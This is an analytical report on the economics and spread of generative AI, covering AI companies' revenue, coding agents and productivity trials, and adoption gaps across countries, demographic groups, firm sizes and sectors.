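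Some AI revenue comes from investors' money. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and rent it computing power, so some of the money they invest returns to them as cloud revenue. This inflates demand for cloud computing more than it inflates Anthropic's own sales. Startups that buy Claude with venture capital do add to Anthropic's revenue. Their engineers use the product, but the payments depend partly on investors' optimism and would shrink if funding did.

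Prices may be too low to last. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so the company spent about $2.09 for each dollar it earned. Anthropic spent $1.03. Some of this spending pays for research and training future models, so the losses don't prove that either company sells its answers below the cost of producing them. But if customers covered all of OpenAI's spending, prices would have to double, and some customers would leave.

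Falling prices, by contrast, make revenue understate the growth in use. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.56 in late October. Part of the fall came from customers switching to cheaper models, so it doesn't mean that an answer of the same quality costs half as much. In the last four weeks of that period, token volume rose 37 percent, while spending rose only 9 percent.

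Spending on infrastructure reflects how much companies expect to sell, not how much customers use. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to buy $895.4 billion of computing power. That is about eleven years of its revenue at October's rate. A data centre built for the expected demand would count as AI investment even if the customers never came.

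### Revenue and labour income

If AI does a growing share of the world's work, its revenue should grow relative to what people earn from working. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to labour. The two developers' latest annualized revenue is therefore

$131 billion / $60 trillion = 0.2 percent

of world labour income. US labour income is about $16 trillion, so the share would be 0.8 percent even if every customer were American.

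Workers in the US spend 5.3 percent of their hours using generative AI. At the average wage, those hours cost employers about $850 billion a year. Even if American workplaces made all $131 billion of the payments, they would pay about 15 cents for every dollar of working time spent using AI. Employees' time is by far the larger cost of using AI, which helps explain why a low price alone doesn't lead firms to use it heavily.

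## Software development, the fastest adopter

Engineering teams account for most of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, and Gallup finds a higher share of daily users in technology than in any other industry. If AI can transform an occupation within a few years, software development is the most likely place to see it. Programmers' use of AI and the amount of code they produce have both grown very fast, but the amount of finished software has grown much less.

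### From completion tools to agents

Programmers have adopted three kinds of AI tool. Completion tools, such as the original GitHub Copilot of 2021, suggest the next few lines as the programmer types. Chatbots write longer pieces of code, which the programmer copies into the project. Agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, take an instruction, read the project's files, edit them, run the tests and revise the code if there are errors.

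The longest series on programmers comes from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, whose *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 percent of developers used AI tools of any kind in 2023, 62 percent in 2024 and 79 percent in 2025. The share of respondents who used agents at work every day rose from 14 percent in 2025 to 37 percent in April 2026, according to a shorter follow-up survey (Stack Overflow, 2026). The essay *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026) puts the turning point in December 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy changed his mind about the tools. That date falls between the two surveys, though one researcher's change of mind can't establish it.

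JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives even higher figures, with 90 percent of professional developers using agents at work at least once a week and 68 percent using them every day. JetBrains, which sells programming software and its own agent, surveyed more than 15,000 developers between May and July 2026 and weighted the answers to represent programmers worldwide. The 90 percent figure looks too high because the shares JetBrains gives for seven leading tools add up to about 110 percent. Nine in ten developers could be using agents only if few of them used more than one of these tools, or if many used tools JetBrains didn't list. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) says 66 percent of AI users worked with coding agents.

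The two surveys' figures for Claude Code are closer. JetBrains found that 39 percent of developers used it at work, up from 18 percent in January. In Stack Overflow's survey, 66 percent of agent users chose it, which would be about 44 percent of AI users (0.66 × 0.66).

Stack Overflow's sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. The question about AI also changed in 2026, so the newest figure isn't fully comparable with earlier ones. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, reports that 80 percent of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. However, the announcement of the results seems to present this as a share of daily users only, in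 which case the share of all respondents would be lower.

Even these respondents limit what they use AI for. Two thirds used it to generate code in areas they knew well, and 61 percent used it for debugging, but only 20 percent used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers depend on. Just under half trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, and 7 percent trusted it with important decisions. Companies are further behind. Only about two in ten in McKinsey's survey were scaling coding agents.

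### How much of the code AI writes

JetBrains also asked developers how they had produced the previous month's code. On average, they said agents had written 47 percent, while they had written 38 percent themselves with some help from AI and 27 percent alone (JetBrains, *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026). The total is 112 percent because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. Scaling the total to 100 percent puts the agents' share at about 42 percent.

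Developers varied widely around this average. About 22 percent had agents write more than 80 percent of their code, and 23 percent still wrote most of theirs by hand. The first group was twice as large in East Asia as in Europe. Developers who mainly use C and C++, languages common in operating systems and embedded devices, wrote 38 percent of their code without AI.

Public code repositories offer a check on adoption that doesn't depend on memory, because many coding agents label the changes they make, known as commits. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code was the labelled author of about 4 percent of commits on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, in February 2026. The December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts 225.8 million labelled commits and pull requests (proposed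 changes that await approval) on public GitHub. Amplifying's count on August 28 was 136.1 million, so agents added about 940,000 a day over those three months.

Labels miss much of AI's contribution because completion tools and chatbots leave no trace, users can switch off an agent's label, and most company code is private. The units also vary. Amplifying counts pull requests for Codex but counts a commit for every prompt given to Replit, another agent. Small and large commits count equally. The counts are convincing evidence of growth but a poor guide to AI's share of all code.

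AI laboratories report the highest shares of AI-written code. Anthropic said in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Its staff have early access to the models and don't pay to use them, so few other firms could match that share yet.

Anthropic is also the best example of how little AI's share of code reveals about the work as a whole. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's statement that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If each line was as useful as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption that each line was as useful is generous.

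A team from METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, far short of an eightfold increase. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. The team tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. On those figures, the pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check the result.

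### Controlled trials

In the best-known trial of AI coding tools, the tools slowed developers down. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to work on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed it had.

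METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, covering 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took less time with AI on average, but the reduction was not statistically significant in either group of developers. For the ten who had also been in the first trial, the estimated reduction was 18 percent (confidence interval from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more). For new recruits it was 4 percent (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

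Becker and colleagues think the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the study. Wide adoption had made it hard to find a control group, and some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided, and one admitted avoiding jobs that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken.

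A newer METR study design gives every participant AI and varies the model. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain from a better model alone. The pilot used a single task with an exact score, which suits AI particularly well.

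Self-reports are harder to interpret. In METR (2026), a survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. The difference could be because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard for their data. If the dashboard would have taken two days to build by hand, AI appears to save two days, but the dashboard is worth less than that to someone who would never have built it without AI.

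The software company Atlassian found that the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The tools improved during that time, so they are unlikely to have become that much less useful. Developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take, or a different mix of developers may have answered.

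### More code than finished software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task records and calendar entries. The firms adopted AI at different times, so the two economists could compare how work changed at firms that had just adopted it with how it changed at firms that had not yet done so. Both coding assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, the obstacle was code review, in which a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and more changes needed revision.

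A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub gives a sense of scale. Agents increased the number of lines of code eightfold but the number of releases by only 30 percent, as Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, report. A standard formula for bottlenecks, Amdahl's law, shows how both numbers can be true:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 - c) + c / s)

Here c is the share of working time that writing code took before AI, and s is how many times faster AI makes that part. If s is 8, a 30 percent gain implies that c was about 0.26. This is plausible, since earlier studies found that developers spend between 9 and 61 percent of their time coding. Even if AI wrote code instantly, the overall gain would rise only from 30 to about 35 percent.

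The result depends on using lines of code to measure speed, and agents may write longer code than people do. If AI made coding only three times as fast, c would be about 0.35, and writing code instantly would raise the gain to 53 percent. A release can also contain more than it used to. Writing code no longer seems to be the main constraint, but how much there is left to gain is less certain.

DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, has found similarly mixed results. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that more than 80 percent of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey said AI had made them more productive. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, adds that AI increases throughput but often reduces stability. According to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), DORA's May 2026 report on returns from AI describes a J-shaped curve, in which productivity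 dips for one to three months and then climbs. That dip is very short compared with the decades it took for electrification to make factories more productive, but it covers learning to use a tool, not redesigning an organisation around it.

Some firms have started the redesign. Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled, which led the company to review its testing, monitoring and ability to undo faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

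Work can go far faster when someone has already settled what the software should do. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervising Claude ported about 535,000 lines of Zig in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. The setting was favourable because Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun. The task was favourable too, because the old program defined the correct behaviour and its tests could detect mistakes, whereas a team inventing a new product has no existing program or tests to work from.

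### Why programmers moved first

An agent that writes code can often find out within seconds whether the code works. Programmers were writing automatic tests decades before agents existed, and these tests let an agent correct itself many times without a person watching. Nearly everything the agent needs is also already text on a computer. It can read a whole codebase in minutes, while a new factory employee has to walk around and ask questions, but it can't learn the reasons behind the code if nobody wrote them down.

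Mistakes are easy to undo before code reaches customers. Version-control software keeps every earlier state of a project, so a programmer can discard an afternoon of an agent's work with one command. So few developers let AI run production systems probably because a database deleted there may be lost permanently. The difficulty of undoing mistakes may also partly explain why C and C++ programmers write more code by hand, since their code often controls hardware that is harder to test automatically.

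Programmers can change tools easily because the code stays the same whichever agent edits it, whereas a hospital might need years to replace its records system. GitHub Copilot's share in JetBrains' surveys fell from 29 to 21 percent in a year, while Codex's rose from 3 to 16 percent in about half a year. The people who build coding agents also use them all day, so they notice faults immediately and can fix them, but no one at an AI company has the same daily experience of nursing or conveyancing.

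Regulation is light as well. Nobody needs a licence to write most software, and few laws dictate how a firm must check it.

### Whether agents have replaced software engineers

In their June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that adoption in software has been exceptionally rapid. They argue that if the occupation with the most capable AI and the fewest regulatory barriers hasn't had mass layoffs, other occupations are even less likely to.

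Narayanan and Kapoor first examine layoffs that companies blamed on AI. The payments company Block announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026 and cited better models, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor had demanded savings. New York State asks firms to say whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. In the first full year more than 160 firms filed notices, and none said it had. By late May one had, covering 46 of about 25,000 workers. Firms may under-report, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, but they may also exaggerate to the press. In one survey, 59 percent of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI because it sounds better than a lack of money.

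They explain this with a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich", in which developers decide what to build, then design and write it, then test it, integrate it and take responsibility for it. AI has reduced the work in the middle stage. The first and last stages still take a lot of work because they require an understanding of users, the business and the codebase, and because somebody has to be accountable. In SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, only 44 percent of agent-written code ended up in the developers' commits, and developers asked for explanations of existing code more often than they asked for new code. The sample isn't representative because the developers volunteered.

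Narayanan and Kapoor expect that cheaper software will lead people to buy much more of it, which could increase the demand for engineers.

The employment data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument less well than the layoff data do. Federal Reserve economists found that employment in coding jobs was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that would leave employment roughly 9 percent lower. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the study can't count the self-employed, who might make up some of the difference. Stack Overflow's survey gives this a little support. The share of respondents working in one-person organisations rose from 4 to 10 percent in a year, although the share who called themselves freelance or self-employed barely changed.

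The opposing view is that the absence of layoffs is the wrong thing to look at, because work can change completely while the number of workers stays the same. The daily work of many programmers did change within about a year. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower* argues that the slowdown METR reported in 2025 was already out of date by the time many people cited it. Today's bottlenecks could also prove temporary. Agents once couldn't run tests or fix their own errors, and both are now among the tasks that AI has sped up.

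Narayanan and Kapoor say that the outer layers resist AI for reasons other than model capability, yet they also say that teams must check what they ship because today's AI is so unreliable. Better models would weaken that reason for checking. They argue that society can keep people accountable through norms and law even if the technical barriers go. It can, but a firm whose rivals have stopped reading every line of code will be under pressure to stop too, and the law covers little ordinary business software. Their case is stronger on deciding what to build, which is hard partly because people disagree about what they want.

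### What other occupations share with software

Few other jobs have all the features that helped programmers. The table gives a rough judgement for three of them.

| Feature | Software | Accounting | Law | Nursing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs already digital | Almost entirely | Mostly | Mostly | Partly |
| Fast automatic check | Often | For sums and reconciliations | For citations, but not for arguments | Rarely |
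| Cheap to undo | Until release | Until filing | Until signing or filing | Often impossible |
| Workers can build their own tools | Yes | Spreadsheets, mostly | Rarely | Rarely |
| Free choice of tools | Often | Confidentiality limits it | Confidentiality limits it | Hospital decides |

Accountants and lawyers could probably follow programmers fairly quickly in using AI for drafting and searching, where the work is digital and the output is easy to discard. But they have no equivalent of the test suite. A contract can look perfect and fail in court five years later, so a lawyer has to read all of it, and review becomes the bottleneck much sooner than it did in software. Outside of paperwork, nursing has hardly any of the features that helped programmers adopt AI quickly.

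Tests on office work suggest that how well AI does a task depends more on whether the result can be checked than on the subject. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave tasks from its own research and publishing work to six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. In earlier tests, it had found models reliable on well-defined tasks but not on open-ended ones. A programmer's test suite turns many open-ended jobs into well-defined ones, and other occupations may have to write down what counts as correct before agents can be as useful to them.

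That could take a long time, but programmers can now do part of it for them. A small accounting firm that could never afford custom software might pay a developer who uses an AI agent for a few days' work and get a program that checks its clients' records. Cheaper software could speed up adoption in other sectors, even where a general chatbot is of little use. Someone at the firm would still have to know what to ask for.

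## Differences between countries, people and firm sizes

Programmers took up AI early, and rich countries, graduates and large firms also use it more than others do. Such gaps are normal a few years after a technology's launch, but it is hard to say how long they will last. Some of the gaps in computer use that the US government first measured in 1984 were still growing more than a decade later.

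### The share of people using AI in each country

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product. Most of the newer figures below are for the second quarter and come from IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The newest figure for the United Arab Emirates comes from a September report by the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026). "Global North" broadly means the richer countries.

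| Share of people aged 15 to 64, percent | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 16.3 | 17.8 | 18.8 |
| Global North | 24.7 | 27.5 | 28.8 |
| Global South | 14.1 | 15.4 | 16.2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 60.9 | 63.4 | 64.3 |
| South Korea | 30.7 | 37.1 | 40.6 |
| United States | 28.3 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Microsoft estimates AI use from anonymised records of activity on its own platforms, adjusted for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. According to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the measure covers only selected AI websites and apps, not AI built into other software, and the data are weak for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Countries with too little data get their region's average,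 which gives several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa identical rates, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026).

Microsoft's estimates look too low, at least for the United States. In August 2026, 60.8 percent of American adults under 65 told the Real-Time Population Survey that they used generative AI, nearly twice Microsoft's 33.0 percent. Surveys may overstate use by a few percentage points, but not by 28. If Microsoft's method misses a larger share of users in some countries than in others, its ranking, which puts the United States 21st, is unreliable too. Its estimates of change over time are probably more reliable.

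Microsoft describes the gap between North and South as widening, and in percentage points it grew from 9.8 in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 a year later. Use grew by about a quarter in both regions, so the ratio between their rates barely changed, with the North's going from 1.75 to 1.78 times the South's. When two regions follow the same S-curve and one starts later, the gap in points grows until growth in the earlier one slows. If use in the South keeps growing at its recent rate, it will reach the North's present level in about three years.

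Internet access seems to explain much of the gap. About 90 percent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 percent in the South. Dividing the first-quarter rates by these shares suggests that 31 percent of internet users in the North used AI, compared with 23 percent in the South. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and 23 percent of them used AI, the gap would shrink by nearly half. This calculation probably overstates the effect of internet access, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already connected. Microsoft also uses internet access to produce its estimates, so some of the relationship between access and AI use comes from the method.

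Language may matter as well. South Korea's rate rose by ten points in under a year, and Microsoft attributes much of the growth in Asia to models that work better in Asian languages. On a standard test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 20 points lower in Japanese than in English, while the later GPT-4o scored 9 points lower. On a harder version of the test, GPT-5's scores in the two languages were within two points of each other. Microsoft's explanation is plausible, since a chatbot is less useful to people if it writes their language poorly. However, the models also improved in English over the same years, so we can't tell from the test scores how much of the growth was due to language.

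### How much Claude people use, and national income

Anthropic measures the amount of use instead of the number of users. Its usage index compares a country's share of conversations with Claude with its share of the working-age population:

usage index = (country's share of Claude use) / (country's share of working-age population)

Anthropic reported that in 2025 its index of Claude use relative to working-age population was 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. The average working-age Singaporean used Claude 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. The index covers only Claude, so it understates AI use in countries where people prefer ChatGPT or a local model.

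Income predicts Claude use well. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person has about 0.7 percent more use per person, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times as much (10^0.7 = 5.0). Poorer countries don't seem to be catching up. Anthropic reports that the differences were stable between August and November 2025, and that by February 2026 the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 percent.

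Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude conversations in poorer countries, while personal use is more common in rich ones. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used Anthropic's data to estimate how much labour cost AI saves in each occupation. In developing economies, a small group of professionals accounted for virtually all of the estimated savings. Some of this concentration is to be expected because Claude attracts programmers everywhere, but that would not by itself explain a difference from high-income economies, where people use the same product.

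### Earlier technologies arrived sooner, but rich countries used them more

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) studied how 25 major technologies of the past two centuries spread through 139 countries. Each technology's diffusion curve has much the same shape across countries, but a country's curve may lie further to the right because the technology arrived later, or lower because people there use less of it even after it has arrived. They call the sideways shift the adoption lag and the vertical shift the intensity of use.

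The average lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country was 42 years. Once technologies arrived, intensity of use in non-Western countries was 47 percent of the Western level. Over the two centuries, lags shortened more in poor countries than in rich ones, so the difference in arrival times narrowed. The gap in intensity, however, was larger for recent technologies than for those invented 200 years ago. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000, and Comin and Mestieri attribute about three quarters of the increase to differences in how technologies spread. In the twentieth century, this effect on incomes came from the growing gap in intensity.

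Generative AI continues the trend towards shorter lags. People in most countries could use ChatGPT soon after its release, and a delay of about three years between South and North is much shorter than 42 years.

It is less clear whether AI repeats the divergence in intensity. The 23-fold difference between Singapore and Nigeria suggests that it does, but Comin and Mestieri allow for income, and in their main calculations they expect a country with twice the income to use twice as much of a technology. Claude use rises less steeply with income. Anthropic estimates that a country with a tenth of the income has a fifth of the use per person, or twice as much use per dollar of GDP, so on that measure poor countries aren't behind in intensity.

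This result could easily change. A few years of data is too little to show whether a country started late or will always use less. Anthropic's country data also come from its consumer product, where a free user's homework question counts the same as an hour-long conversation spent on paid work on a financial model. If the expensive uses are concentrated in rich countries, as Fan and Nguyen's estimates suggest, counting conversations misses much of the gap between rich and poorer countries.

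### American states

Within the United States, the differences are shrinking. The five states with the highest Claude use per person accounted for 30 percent of the total across states in August 2025 and 24 percent the following February. To estimate how long it would take for use to even out, Anthropic assumed that every state moves towards an index of 1 at a steady proportional rate:

ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months ago)

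The lower β is, the faster the states converge. At a β of 0.99, closing half the gap between them takes 17 years, a pace Anthropic considers typical of important twentieth-century technologies. The data for August and November 2025 gave values between 0.76 and 0.89, which imply that states would be roughly equal within two to five years. With the February data, Anthropic lengthened its estimate to five to nine years.

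There are good reasons to expect convergence to take longer still. Random error can look like convergence, because a state that happened to score high in one sample will tend to score lower in the next. Anthropic tried to correct for this, but its corrected estimates are imprecise. The model also assumes that all states end up equal, although the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs explains nearly two thirds of the current differences, and that share changes slowly. Anthropic's historical benchmark of about 50 years comes from research on how long hiring in jobs related to a new technology took to spread across the country, and chatting with Claude can spread much more easily than jobs can.

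### Graduates, age groups, men and women

Bick and colleagues compared generative AI directly with the PC by calculating the share of US workers in each group who used generative AI for their job in 2024 and the share who used a computer in 1984. The AI rates below predate the correction that raised the overall rate to about 32 percent.

| Group of workers | Generative AI in 2024, percent | Computers in 1984, percent |
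|---|---|---|
| No bachelor's degree | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| Bachelor's degree | 36.2 | 42.5 |
| Graduate degree | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 28.7 | 24.8 |
| Aged 30 to 39 | 31.0 | 29.5 |
| Aged 40 to 49 | 30.5 | 24.6 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 17.5 | 19.4 |
| Men | 29.1 | 21.6 |
| Women | 23.5 | 29.6 |

Graduates were about twice as likely as other workers to use either technology. Use of both was highest among people in their thirties and lowest among those over 50. Higher earners also used both more, but that doesn't show that either technology raised their pay. In the 1990s the economists John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found that German workers who used pencils also earned more.

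Men were more likely than women to use AI, but women were more likely to use computers in 1984 because secretaries and other office staff, most of whom were women, were among the first to get them. The text of Bick and colleagues' paper gives the gaps as 7.5 points for AI and 6 for computers, but the rates in its chart, which are used here, imply 5.6 and 8.0 and fit the overall averages better.

Across occupations, the rates of computer use in 1984 and AI use had a correlation of 0.66, so early computer use accounts for a little under half of the variation in AI use (0.66² = 0.44). Office staff are again an exception, because they used computers very early but use AI less than researchers expected from their tasks. Managers use it more than expected.

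Evidence on whether these gaps are closing is patchy. In Pew's February 2026 survey, adults under 30 were still nearly three times as likely to use chatbots as those aged 65 and over. The gap between men and women may have closed among ChatGPT users. OpenAI's 2025 study found that, among users with typically masculine or feminine first names, the share with feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025.

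Women may still be behind in their use of agents. Only 12 percent of the roughly 9,700 Claude users Anthropic surveyed were women. Compared with men in similar occupations, the share of their sessions that took place in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower, and they handed over whole tasks less often (7.3 points lower). Anthropic left out people who used Claude infrequently, so the survey isn't representative of the population or even of Claude's users, but it suggests that two groups can have equal adoption rates and still use AI very differently.

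Early gaps in computer use at work lasted for more than a decade. By 1997, about three quarters of graduates used a computer for their job, compared with a little over a third of workers who had only finished high school. The gap had grown from a little over 20 points in 1984 to about 40, although graduates remained about twice as likely to use one. Women still led men by more than ten points. These gaps reflected the kinds of jobs people had, and cheaper computers made little difference to people who didn't work at a desk.

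If AI follows the same course, the gap between graduates and other workers will widen in percentage points for some years, even as use rises in both groups. It could close sooner because people can use chatbots on their phones, and some workers without desks already use AI. In Bick and colleagues' later survey, about half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers did. Employers could also help close the gap. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found smaller demographic gaps where employers encouraged workers to use chatbots.

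### Large firms, small firms and sectors

Among US firms, AI use rises with size mainly above 50 employees. Willison averaged the Census Bureau's six surveys up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5 percent of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9 percent of those with 50 to 99. Among smaller firms, the rate varied little, at 23.8 percent for those with 20 to 49 employees, 22.1 percent for 10 to 19 and 21.1 percent for 5 to 9.

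Among the smallest firms, those with one to four employees, 23.3 percent reported using AI, slightly more than in the next two size groups. An owner with two employees can start using a chatbot without asking anyone and knows whether the firm uses one. In a firm of 15 people, the person who fills in the Census form may not know whether colleagues use one.

Large firms are more likely to use AI partly because they have more employees, any of whom might use it. If each employee had an independent 3 percent chance of introducing AI at work, about 19 percent of firms with seven employees would use it, but practically every firm with 250 would. The actual rate for large firms is far lower, so respondents there must mean something more substantial than one employee using a chatbot. The gap between large and small firms is therefore a poor guide to whether an employee of a large firm is more likely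 to use AI.

AI use differs more between sectors than between firm sizes. In May 2026, 39.7 percent of businesses in the information sector and 33.9 percent in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14 percent in retail, according to the Census Bureau. Businesses in all three sectors expected little change within six months. About 17 percent of retailers expected to be using AI by then, still less than half the information sector's rate in May.

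The gap between large and small firms is wider in Europe, at more than three to one, compared with less than two to one in the US. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that about 55 percent of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in 2025, compared with 17 percent of those with 10 to 49. Large firms may be further ahead in Eurostat's figures because it asks about a list of specific technologies, including older kinds of machine learning that few small firms could ever run. Among all firms with at least ten employees, 20 percent used AI, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier, and countries ranged from 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark. The OECD's average for its member countries in 2025 was also about 20 percent.

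### Why an average can rise while most firms hardly change

Small firms are now adopting AI in noticeable numbers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Census Bureau found a significant increase only among firms with at least 20 employees. The national rate then rose from 19.8 percent in May to 25.0 percent in November. Firms with 50 or more employees can't have caused much of that rise. They are only 5 percent of all firms, so even a ten-point rise in their rate would have added only half a point to the national rate.

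Still, three quarters of firms say they don't use AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) likewise find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

Averages of hours or spending can be even more misleading. Suppose an economy has 98 firms with 10 employees each and 2 firms with 500 each. At first, AI takes up 2 percent of working hours in the small firms and 4 percent in the large ones. Then the large firms reorganise their work around AI and their share rises to 16 percent, while the small firms change nothing.

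| | Employees | Share of hours before, percent | Share of hours after, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 small firms | 980 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 large firms | 1,000 | 4 | 16 |
| Whole economy | 1,980 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose two large firms in a country of 100 firms employ half of all workers. If AI use grows only at those two, the national average could triple while the other 98 firms work as they did before. The change would affect half of all employees, but someone who saw only the average might conclude that AI was spreading throughout the economy.

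Spending is similarly uneven in Ramp's data, where the top 1 percent of paying customers spend more than 600 times as much per employee as the median paying customer.

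## Whether adoption levelled off or sped up in 2025 and 2026

Three closely watched measures of AI use in the US have levelled off or fallen at some point since the spring of 2025, each time suggesting that the boom might be ending. Ramp's index of business payments soon started rising again, and the Census Bureau's rate for large firms has risen steeply under a new survey question. The third measure, the share of workers using generative AI, dropped in August 2026. That drop is still unexplained, though other evidence suggests that use didn't actually fall.

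### Ramp's index in 2025

*New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported that the share of Ramp's customers paying for AI levelled off at 41 percent in May 2025, after ten months of growth. Mousicos connected the pause with disappointing results, citing S&P Global's finding that 42 percent of companies were abandoning most of their generative AI pilots, up from 17 percent a year earlier.

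The share reached 44.8 percent in October, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), and then stalled again at 45 percent in November. In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025), Kharazian wrote that growth could restart if models improved, or if early adopters found the best uses for AI and other firms copied them. Kharazian thought the second was more likely because adoption was still rising in retail, construction and manufacturing, where it had been low.

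Growth restarted, and by September 2026 the share was 55.9 percent. The index rose by about 0.7 percentage points a month between May and September 2025, and by 1.1 points a month from November 2025 to September 2026. Ramp's sample grew from around 30,000 firms to more than 85,000 over the whole period, so a change in its customers may account for some of the difference.

Better models seem to have mattered at least as much as copying. The share of firms paying Anthropic tripled from 14.3 percent in October 2025 to 43.8 percent in September 2026, while OpenAI's share rose only from 35.8 to 40.6 percent. Since 55.9 percent of firms paid for any AI in September 2026, at least 28.5 percent must have paid both companies (43.8 + 40.6 - 55.9). In October 2025 that overlap was at most 14.3 percent, the share paying Anthropic at all, so it has at least roughly doubled. The index does not capture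 this growth because it counts each firm once, however many suppliers the firm pays.

Adoption paused again in the summer of 2026. The share was 56 percent in July, according to TechInformed, and 55.2 percent in August, according to Ramp. By September it was back to 55.9 percent. The July figure came from a smaller sample of firms, so the small dip may not be real.

### Large firms in the Census survey

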